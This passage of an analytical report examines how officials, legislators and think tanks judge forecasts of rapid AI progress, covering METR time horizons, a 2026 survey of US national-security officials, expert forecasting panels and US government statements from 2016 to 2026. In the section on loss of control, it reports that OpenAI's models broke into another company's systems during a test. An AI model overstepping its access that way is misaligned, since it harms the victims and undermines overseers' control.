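# How Policy Communities See the Prospect of Rapid Progress in General-Purpose AI

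## Policy communities and the meaning of rapid AI progress

The *policy community* for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the officials, legislators, legislative staff and think-tank researchers who work on government AI policy and supply its ideas. In the 2020s this community has had to judge the claim that AI may soon match or exceed people at most cognitive work. Those who take the claim seriously disagree widely about the date. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that some leaders of AI companies expect such systems within one to four years, while the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. Whether a ministry plans for 2028 or 2047 will affect whom it hires and what laws it writes.

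### Who decides what

Executive government consists of the ministries, agencies, armed forces and intelligence services that carry out the law. Its officials decide what the state buys, which exports need a licence and how an old statute applies to a new product. They answer to a minister or a president, and courts and auditors can check their work. They mostly want research that answers the question they face before the deadline, and much of it comes from their own analysts, from contractors and from intelligence that outsiders never see. In a June 2026 memorandum, for example, the US president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its decade-old policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Officials have to draft the new policy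 whether or not experts agree about where AI is heading.

Legislatures pass laws, approve spending and question the executive. Their members answer to voters and parties, and few have time to specialise, so they depend on staff, committee hearings and parliamentary research services. Research tends to reach them as a two-page brief or an hour of testimony, and members may use it to form a view or to defend one they already hold. In July 2026, for example, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

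Think tanks do not decide policy, but they choose what to study and recommend. They answer to boards, funders and the officials whose attention they need. RAND paid for its review from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and states that donors do not influence its findings. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, supported the Institute for Security and Technology's survey. Funding matters even if both documents are trustworthy, because a think tank can study only what somebody will pay for.

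### The terms

*General-purpose AI* means systems that can do many kinds of task. The term excludes chess programs but includes large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, because the same model can translate a contract, draft a press release and find the error in a spreadsheet. It also includes *agents*, which are language models with software tools that let them carry out a chain of steps on their own.

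*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks. A firm could use a single AGI system as a tax lawyer, a structural engineer or a budget analyst, and get results as good as those of people in these jobs. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Such a system would be better than the leading mathematicians at mathematics, than any general staff at military planning, and than any trade delegation at negotiating.

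A *timeline* is a person's forecast of when a stated capability will arrive. In 2020, the median timeline for AGI among users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, was about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033. *Rapid progress* means that general-purpose AI reaches expert level across most cognitive work within about ten years. If that happens, a treasury official in 2036 will be able to ask an AI system to estimate the cost of a pension reform and get back work that the department's own economists could not improve.

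AGI has the least settled meaning of these terms. Sarma and colleagues mostly use it for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but they also list several other definitions. One requires AI to outperform the best professionals, while others use the typical worker as the benchmark. Another compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, and on that scale GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. Yet another defines AGI by economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, regardless of the system's abilities.

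The choice of definition greatly affects both forecasts and policy advice. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### Four beliefs that people run together

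Saying that an official "takes AI seriously" can mean that the official believes that capabilities will advance fast, that people and organisations will adopt them fast, that the result will be dangerous, or that government should act now.

There are good reasons to separate forecasts of AI capabilities from judgments about their effects, their dangers and the right policy response. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists from its spread into ordinary products, usually called *diffusion*, and both from measurable effects on the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. A system well short of AGI could still be dangerous if it helped an attacker break into a network or work with a pathogen. Two people with identical forecasts may also want different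 policies because they differ in what they value, what they are able to do and how much risk they will accept.

Two invented officials illustrate the point. The first, Dunmore, works in a labour ministry. She expects AI to reach expert level at most desk work by 2032, but thinks employers will need decades to reorganise around it. She sees no danger in AI and would not change the law. Of the four beliefs, she holds only the one in fast capability. A year later, a run of disappointing models persuades her that capability has stalled. But chat assistants have appeared in every office she visits, and she now expects nearly every worker to have one by 2029. She considers them as harmless as spreadsheets and thinks they need as little legislation. She now believes in fast adoption instead of fast capability, so she still holds only one of the four beliefs.

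Pell buys software for an interior ministry. He thinks that AI models have stopped improving and that his department will be the last to use them. He worries that existing models give criminals dangerous help, but he opposes new rules because any rule his ministry could write would restrict honest firms and not criminals. Later he decides that defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and he stops worrying. He then starts to press for an immediate law because he has found that vendors are selling ministries AI that does not work, and he wants independent tests before the state buys any more.

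People can want AI regulation without being impressed by the technology, as Pell illustrates. People who call for urgent action can also disagree about what to do. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, for example, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users), so it urges faster adoption.

### How fast capability is moving

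For the belief about capability, people in policy often cite the *50% time horizon*, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

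The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR's running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns against reading it as how long a model can work alone. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

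The first four values below come from METR's January revision (METR, 2026). The last is a METR figure reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
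| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over one year, the horizon would grow about 3.6-fold at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest. The estimates also depend on the mix of tasks. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent when it switched to a new task set, though the model had not changed. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fit, so its later values differ somewhat from the January ones.

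METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person that long. By January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

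Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's time horizon was within that easier range, so part of the growth since 2023 represents less progress than the multiples suggest.

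METR's next attempt came in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new evaluations that bear on the automation of AI research. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. The models kept improving on work that a computer can check. They did less well on work that needs judgment. When METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations, the staff found none of the results useful.

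Earlier that month, METR had estimated that the benchmark scores of models from the AI company Anthropic were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

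The series is strong evidence that AI has improved very quickly at well-specified technical tasks, but weak evidence about messier work. It cannot settle the other three beliefs, though people have used it to support them. METR did not measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover, yet The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who take the chart as proof that AGI is close, safety advocates who take it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments.

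### Three ways of learning what policy people believe

The most direct way to learn what policy communities believe is to survey them. Researchers can promise respondents confidentiality and ask about each of the four beliefs separately. The results depend on who answers and how the questions are worded. The Institute for Security and Technology found its 111 national-security respondents through professional networks, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that people who already think AI is important may be over-represented. Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of the same definition can shift a median timeline by ten to fifteen years.

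Speeches, strategies and hearing transcripts record the views of people who would never fill in a questionnaire, and they carry dates, so readers can see how those views change. But people may adjust what they say in public to suit their audience. Their policy positions can also be hard to interpret. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together, and President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Their disagreement reveals little about how fast they expect AI to advance, since a person might oppose a slowdown either because they expect slow progress and see no need for one, or because they expect rapid progress and want to get there first.

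The last kind of evidence is what institutions fund and plan for. It is harder to fake, because money spent on one programme cannot be spent on another, but it can mislead in both directions. Defence planners prepare for attacks they consider unlikely, and Sarma and colleagues urge governments to treat AGI the same way, so a ministry with an AGI contingency plan may well doubt that AGI is coming. An empty budget line is just as ambiguous, since officials may be worried but lack the authority, staff or votes to act. A department's spending this year also reflects what its officials believed when they drafted the budget request, often more than a year earlier, and on any of METR's doubling times, the time horizon of AI systems has more than tripled since then.

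## What surveys of officials and experts show

In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), most American national-security officials who work on AI expected human-level systems by the early 2030s. A panel of AI experts, asked in the same months about a more demanding kind of system, gave a median forecast of 2050. IST's researchers knew of no earlier public data on what the national-security community thinks AI can do. Their survey is the most detailed evidence of what people inside the US government believe about AI, but its respondents were a small and unusual group.

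### Who answered the IST survey

IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Its staff found people through their professional networks and asked them to suggest others. IST offered each person $150 to answer more than 70 questions, which took 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen people answered in an interview, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think some of them may have felt pressure to give respectable answers.

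The Future of Life Institute funded the work and partnered with IST on it. The institute has called for a ban on superintelligence, so it has an interest in results that show officials are worried. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nobody could have dictated the 111 confidential answers.

Eighty-seven percent of the respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of these had served in the Defense Department, about a third in the State Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President. Only 17 percent had worked in or for Congress. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-authored the survey, said her institute had previously found such people very difficult to reach (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and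 Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

Of the respondents to IST's survey, 93 percent had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI's risks or opportunities as part of their job. They are closer to a group of government AI specialists than to a cross-section of officials. An officer who buys trucks for the army might answer very differently, and IST did not seek out such officers.

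### When they expect human-level AI

IST defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems (for artificial superintelligence) as those that would significantly surpass humans in all domains. The definitions do not specify whether "human-level" means the level of a typical worker or a leading expert, what the system may cost to run, or whether anyone outside the laboratory must be able to use it.

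For each kind of system, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of its arrival. The median 50 percent year for AGI-like systems was 2032. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 63 percent of respondents expected such systems by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035. Most of this group therefore expects something close to rapid progress.

The median forecast for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, and 81 percent expected the step to take ten years or less. Twenty respondents said it would never happen. That is 18 percent of the sample if everyone answered, a large share for a group so confident about AGI itself. In the open comments, a few respondents rejected AGI as a useful concept for policy.

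Seventeen respondents gave years that contradicted each other. For example, someone might have given a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2035 but a 50 percent chance by 2030. IST kept only the middle year from each of these answers. This probably had little effect on the median of 2032, since seventeen confused answers would not move it far unless most of them erred in the same direction. But the contradictions suggest that about one in seven respondents was not used to giving forecasts in this form, which is a reason not to read much into the difference between 2032 and, say, 2034.

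### Warning signs, control and catastrophe

Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and the same share were sceptical. Only 5 percent were very confident.

Respondents disagreed much more about losing control. IST asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Part of that spread may come from the wording, since "outside human control" could mean a system that nobody can ever shut down or an agent that briefly escapes its restrictions.

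Under the looser reading, the event has already happened. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, six days after the survey closed, that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Anyone using that reading should have answered close to 100 percent.

Respondents gave lower probabilities for catastrophe. When IST asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 percent put the probability at 10 percent or more. Most gave lower figures, typically between 1 and 5 percent. A majority put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within 50 years below 1 percent. Many of these officials therefore think that AI may well escape human control, but that the result will probably not be a disaster on that scale.

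IST also asked what probability of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name one. When IST compared each person's limit with their own estimate of the risk, 61 percent had put the risk at or above their limit.

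Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61 percent amounts to 34 people, or 31 percent of the full sample. Respondents chose from ranges instead of giving exact numbers. Twenty-five of the 34 put the risk in a higher range than their limit. The other nine put both in the same range, and some of them may consider the risk slightly below the limit. The finding does not show that most of the sample considers the field's risks unacceptable, though it is striking that anyone working in the field does.

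Tkeshelashvili and another speaker at the launch event overstated some of the survey's results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say in one chart's heading that most experts place the risk above their own threshold, but only 45 percent of the 56 did. At the launch event, according to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, so at least half thought this was more likely not to happen. Another speaker said that 70 percent believed AI already raises the risk of biological weapons, but only 33 percent believed this, while another 37 percent expected it within two or three years. Only 25 people answered that part of the survey.

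Respondents' forecasts did not lead them to agree about policy. On the trade-off between the speed of AI development and its safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. The threat they most often ranked in their top three was deliberate misuse by adversaries (72 percent), compared with 39 percent for people gradually ceding decisions to AI. They agreed most on narrow prohibitions. Nearly all (96 percent) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official could hold this view regardless of when, or whether, they expected AGI.

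### What the people who did not answer might think

Two-thirds of the people IST invited did not complete the survey, so the views of all invitees could differ widely from those of the respondents. If all 111 respondents answered the question about AGI-like systems, the 80 percent who expect them by 2035 are about 89 people. The share of all 350 invitees who hold that view could then be anywhere from about 25 percent, if none of the other 239 share it, to about 94 percent, if all of them do.

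The same calculation can be written as

share = 0.32 × 0.80 + 0.68 × u

where 0.32 is the fraction of invitees who answered, 0.68 is the fraction who did not, and u is the unknown share of non-respondents who expect AGI by 2035. If they are half as likely as respondents to expect it, u is 0.40 and the share among all invitees is about 53 percent. For a majority of invitees to expect AGI by 2035, at least 87 of the 239 non-respondents, or 36 percent, would have to agree with the people who answered.

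This is an illustration, not an estimate. IST calculates each percentage from the valid answers to that question, so the 80 percent may represent fewer than 89 people, which would make the possible range wider. The extremes are also unlikely, because 239 people would rarely all agree.

The true share is probably below 80 percent, since people who think AI matters have more reason to spend 40 minutes answering questions about it. But busy officials also ignore surveys on subjects they care about, and the $150 payment is unlikely to have persuaded many retired generals to take part. The calculation also covers only the 350 invitations IST sent, all to people from its own networks, so it can't show what the rest of the national-security community believes.

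### Why a panel of forecasters gives a later date

The panel with the median of 2050 belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised IST on its questions and supplied two authors for IST's report. The institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who have a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

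| | IST survey | Forecasting Research Institute panel |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 111 US national-security practitioners and experts | AI experts, with superforecasters reported separately |
| Standard for AGI | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks |
| Cost and availability | Not specified | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
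| What the date refers to | Emergence of AGI-like systems | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 |
| Median | 2032 | 2050 (superforecasters 2047) |

The two medians are 18 years apart, probably largely because the definitions differ. An IST respondent might consider a system AGI-like if it could do the work of a competent professional in most fields. The same system would fail the panel's test if it were merely average at tax law or cost ten times as much as a tax lawyer. Sarma and colleagues list framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and these two definitions differ in substance as well as wording.

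The panel's forecasts for narrower skills fit this explanation. Its median expert saw an even chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Someone who held that view and considered such a system close enough to human level could give IST a date in the early 2030s.

Conditioning, by contrast, makes the gap look smaller. The 2050 median applies only if most panellists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. If it does happen, the panel's medians give a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. A forecaster who held all these median views would put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. That chance would reach 50 percent only in about 2057, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. IST's respondents gave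 the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance outright, so the like-for-like gap is closer to 25 years than to 18.

Answers to the panel's question also depend on what respondents expect other people to say. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks half the panel will dispute it until 2042, should answer 2042. The forum writer titotal criticised an earlier question of this type in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel), and the institute revised the wording in response. A commenter on that post pointed out that researchers often ask people about others' views because it makes them more candid about their own. That is a fair defence of the method, but the answers are still forecasts of when panellists will agree, rather than of the technology itself.

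Differences between the respondents may also explain part of the gap. The IST respondents may expect faster progress because AI is their job, or because colleagues who doubted it declined the invitation. Profession alone probably explains little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* counts 119 experts on the panel who work on AI policy, at organisations such as Brookings, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the panel's first three rounds, their forecasts did not differ systematically from those of computer scientists, economists or people in industry. If that still held in 2026, think-tank staff on the panel would also put AGI at around 2050 under the panel's strict definition. Measuring precisely how much each explanation contributes would require asking both groups the same question.

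Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that the timelines of IST's respondents are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and a Metaculus question. But the Metaculus question asks about "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains. The 80,000 Hours review *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that Metaculus forecasts seem to come from people who are unusually interested in AI. The same is true of IST's respondents, so their agreement with Metaculus supports their timelines less than it appears to.

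None of this shows that 2050 is the better forecast, and the panel's experts may have been too cautious about at least one measure of progress. In the spring of 2026, they expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In early May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts could still be right about tax lawyers in 2050 if they were wrong about software tasks in 2026, but the METR result is some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late.

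Unlike a single survey, the panel questions the same people repeatedly. Sarma and colleagues note that this may help to separate real changes of mind from noise, which comparisons between different samples cannot do. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Superforecasters raised theirs by more, from 7.50 to 7.89. The scores also show that a late date for AGI need not imply small effects, since an expert on this panel can put AGI in 2050 and still expect AI to matter as much as electricity by 2040.

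Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the surveys show that AI researchers have learned much. The researchers' median forecast moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in the 2023 survey. This may be a response to better AI, or it may continue an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The panel's forecast of 2050 fits that habit, since it is 24 years from the survey date. The IST respondents' forecast of 2032 breaks with it, since it is only six years away.

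### Earlier surveys of politicians and officials

Earlier surveys of policymakers dealt mainly with AI's effects and how to regulate it. They are useful as history, but they do not show when respondents expected advanced general-purpose AI to arrive.

The international law firm Clifford Chance (2021) and the consultancy Milltown Partners commissioned a survey of 1,000 people around the world who create or influence AI rules. Most were optimistic about what AI could do for society and the economy, but only a third were confident that rule-makers could design suitable rules with good long-term effects.

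The University of York's *What policy-makers think about AI* describes a nine-week pilot survey of policymakers that researchers on the AI Futures project ran around the same time. The researchers also interviewed academics, decision-makers and other prominent thinkers, so the interviews do not represent policymakers alone. The pilot respondents were unsure what AI meant and what it could do, but most wanted the UK to have some AI-specific regulation. The York researchers call this a contradiction, but it need not be one, because people often want rules for things they do not understand, perhaps because they do not understand them.

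In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, YouGov questioned 108 British members of Parliament for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). While 44 percent felt optimistic about AI, only 23 percent felt that they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The survey also asked about their worries over jobs, fairness and the speed of developments, and whether existing regulators were competent to govern AI. The sample matched the make-up of the House of Commons, but with 108 members the 44 percent could easily be off by eight or nine points. The survey also predates nearly every AI system that MPs use today.

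The best evidence of change comes from American local government. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. Both times, they asked the same questions about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, its overall effect up to 2100, and which policies would help.

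The local officials quickly became more pessimistic about AI. In 2022, 37 percent expected its overall effect to be positive and 35 percent expected it to be negative. A year later, the figures were 22 and 55 percent. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, but a widely used product seems to have changed these officials' views more in a year than the expert panel's views changed between 2025 and 2026.

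The officials' fears were mostly about everyday harms. Most expected more surveillance (83 percent) and more misinformation (69 percent), and 48 percent expected fewer jobs in their area, while 17 percent expected more. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked about international conflict or the chance of a great-power war, subjects that IST's respondents discussed at length. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years.

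Democratic and Republican officials gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits. They differed more over policy, although that gap narrowed as support for regulation rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

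## What governments have said and done, 2016 to 2026

There seems to be no survey of what American officials thought about AGI ten years ago, but the White House and the Pentagon put their views in writing at the time. In October 2016, the White House considered human-level AI very unlikely before 2036. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", two weeks after calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

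### Two assessments before ChatGPT

In 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In the covering letter, President Obama's science adviser and the US chief technology officer wrote that machines were very unlikely to show broadly applicable intelligence at or above the human level within 20 years. In the main text, the council defined general AI as a system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and put it "at least decades" away.

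The council attributed this judgment to a consensus of private-sector experts and said it agreed, but it did not name the experts or cite a survey of them. In a footnote, it gave the range of expert opinion on when AGI would arrive as 2030, then 14 years away, to centuries in the future, which is very wide for a consensus.

The council had two main reasons for its view. First, AI researchers had often been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Second, every narrow AI problem seemed to need its own methods, so the council thought it infeasible to build general intelligence by extending any one narrow system. Large language models have since greatly weakened the second reason, but past overoptimism is still a fair argument against trusting early dates.

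The National Science and Technology Council noted that the rapid improvement in image recognition had surprised AI experts. On a well-known test, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent. Even so, the council relied on experts to estimate when AGI might arrive.

The council concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the worries were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems AI already posed, and fund research on longer-term ones. This argument is good if AGI is decades away but much weaker if it is five years away, because a government might then want emergency plans or controls on the largest AI projects that it would never otherwise consider.

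The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, nevertheless called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the White House had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended long-term research. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected that officials had cited a comparison between AI and mobile computing. He argued that the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison, and guessed that officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public.

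The council's clearest belief of the four was in adoption. It expected AI to automate many tasks, with the worst effects on low-wage workers. It also wanted the government to act on some matters, such as training workers and adapting the rules for drones and self-driving cars. It did not expect machines to match people's general abilities soon, and it considered the danger from superintelligence speculative.

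Three months later, the Pentagon received a similar answer in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. The Pentagon office that commissioned the study seems to have been more ambitious than its advisers. It wrote in its instructions that "we must develop the science base" for AGI, because existing robots coped badly with unfamiliar environments, and asked whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs. JASON replied, "Generally speaking, no." It saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI, and advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest.

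JASON's findings and recommendations describe the state of research in 2016 and give no date for AGI. For a forecast, JASON quoted a panel of AI researchers convened by Stanford University, which published a report covering the years to 2030. The panel thought that nobody was likely to develop machines with long-term goals of their own in the near future.

JASON also relied on different people from those the White House consulted. Its briefings were unclassified and came largely from academics, whereas the White House credited private-sector experts. The agreement between the two documents is therefore some evidence for their shared conclusions, although both cite the Stanford panel. JASON's choice of speakers seems odd given its own finding that cutting-edge AI research increasingly required data and computing power that only large organisations had. In June 2017, five months after JASON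 reported, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. JASON had described the research of its day fairly, but its description gave the Pentagon almost no warning of the advances that followed.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of safety tests. Probably no model had been trained with that much computation at the time. The American and British governments also set up institutes to test advanced AI. These actions suggest that officials expected larger models to be more capable and possibly dangerous, but do not show that they expected AGI. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

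The most direct statement came from Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. Klein called the episode "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan defined AGI as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Buchanan treated its arrival in the near future as a real possibility throughout.

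Klein's title is stronger than Buchanan's quoted remarks. When Klein said that AGI was two or three years away, Buchanan called for "intellectual humility". He added that someone could look at the trend and conclude that AGI was coming "pretty soon" without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. Marcus took this as doubt about the date. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan's uncertainty was more about what the government should do, and Marcus accepted that this might be right. Buchanan was also only one official. His remarks are good evidence that the president's main AI adviser took early AGI seriously, but they do not show that the departments of labour or agriculture had thought about it.

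Marcus put the chance of AGI within two or three years at almost zero. He argued that AI companies profit when people think AGI is close, and that they had fooled many officials who lack technical training. He listed abilities that he thought AGI would need and language models still lacked, such as reasoning reliably about abstractions and keeping track of facts about individuals without inventing any. He had published the same list in 2001. He also cited the lukewarm reception of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released.

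Marcus's argument from GPT-4.5 is weaker now, because the longest time horizon METR has measured has since grown from about an hour to at least 16 hours. His list of missing abilities is harder to dismiss, because his complaint was about reliability, and a model can have a long time horizon while failing half the time. His forecast period ends between March 2027 and March 2028, so he could still be right.

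Marcus also claimed that export controls on chips and heavy spending on data centres depend almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is near. This seems too strong, at least for chips. The US first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released, and a government might want such limits just to slow a rival's weapons research. But he was right that Klein and Buchanan spent little time on what the government should do if AGI is late. A data centre is a much worse investment if the expected demand never comes.

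### Trump, Sacks and the word "hoax"

Marcus also guessed that David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, believed AGI was imminent. By August 2025, however, Sacks was saying on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models were performing at similar levels and no company had pulled far ahead. In September 2026, he described the panic about AI as a political ploy, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic with a warning about the dangers of AI. The 2026 remarks concern other people's motives rather than the speed of progress, and Sacks could believe them whatever he expected from the technology.

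In the same week, Jensen Huang of Nvidia put Trump on speakerphone at a technology summit in Los Angeles, and Trump told the audience that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* also reports that he said "we have to be careful" but that this did not mean stopping an industry. On social media, he called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a hoax, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

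Trump was denying the danger of catastrophe in these remarks, not expressing general scepticism about AI. At the summit, he called data centres the oil of the next 20 to 25 years, so he presumably expects people to use a great deal of AI. In October, he wrote that many people consider super intelligence bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He said little about when, or whether, he expects AI to match people at most cognitive work.

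President Trump's advisers disagreed about regulation. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Atlantic, says the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were open to it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted the government not to interfere. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already cut ties with Anthropic because the company would not drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Hegseth seems to have considered existing AI useful enough to justify the dispute.

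This account is second-hand, and the advisers may have given different reasons in private. Taken at face value, it shows a split only over whether government should act. Bessent could favour regulation because he fears for the banks, and Lutnick could oppose it even if he expects AGI in 2028.

### The accord and the new name

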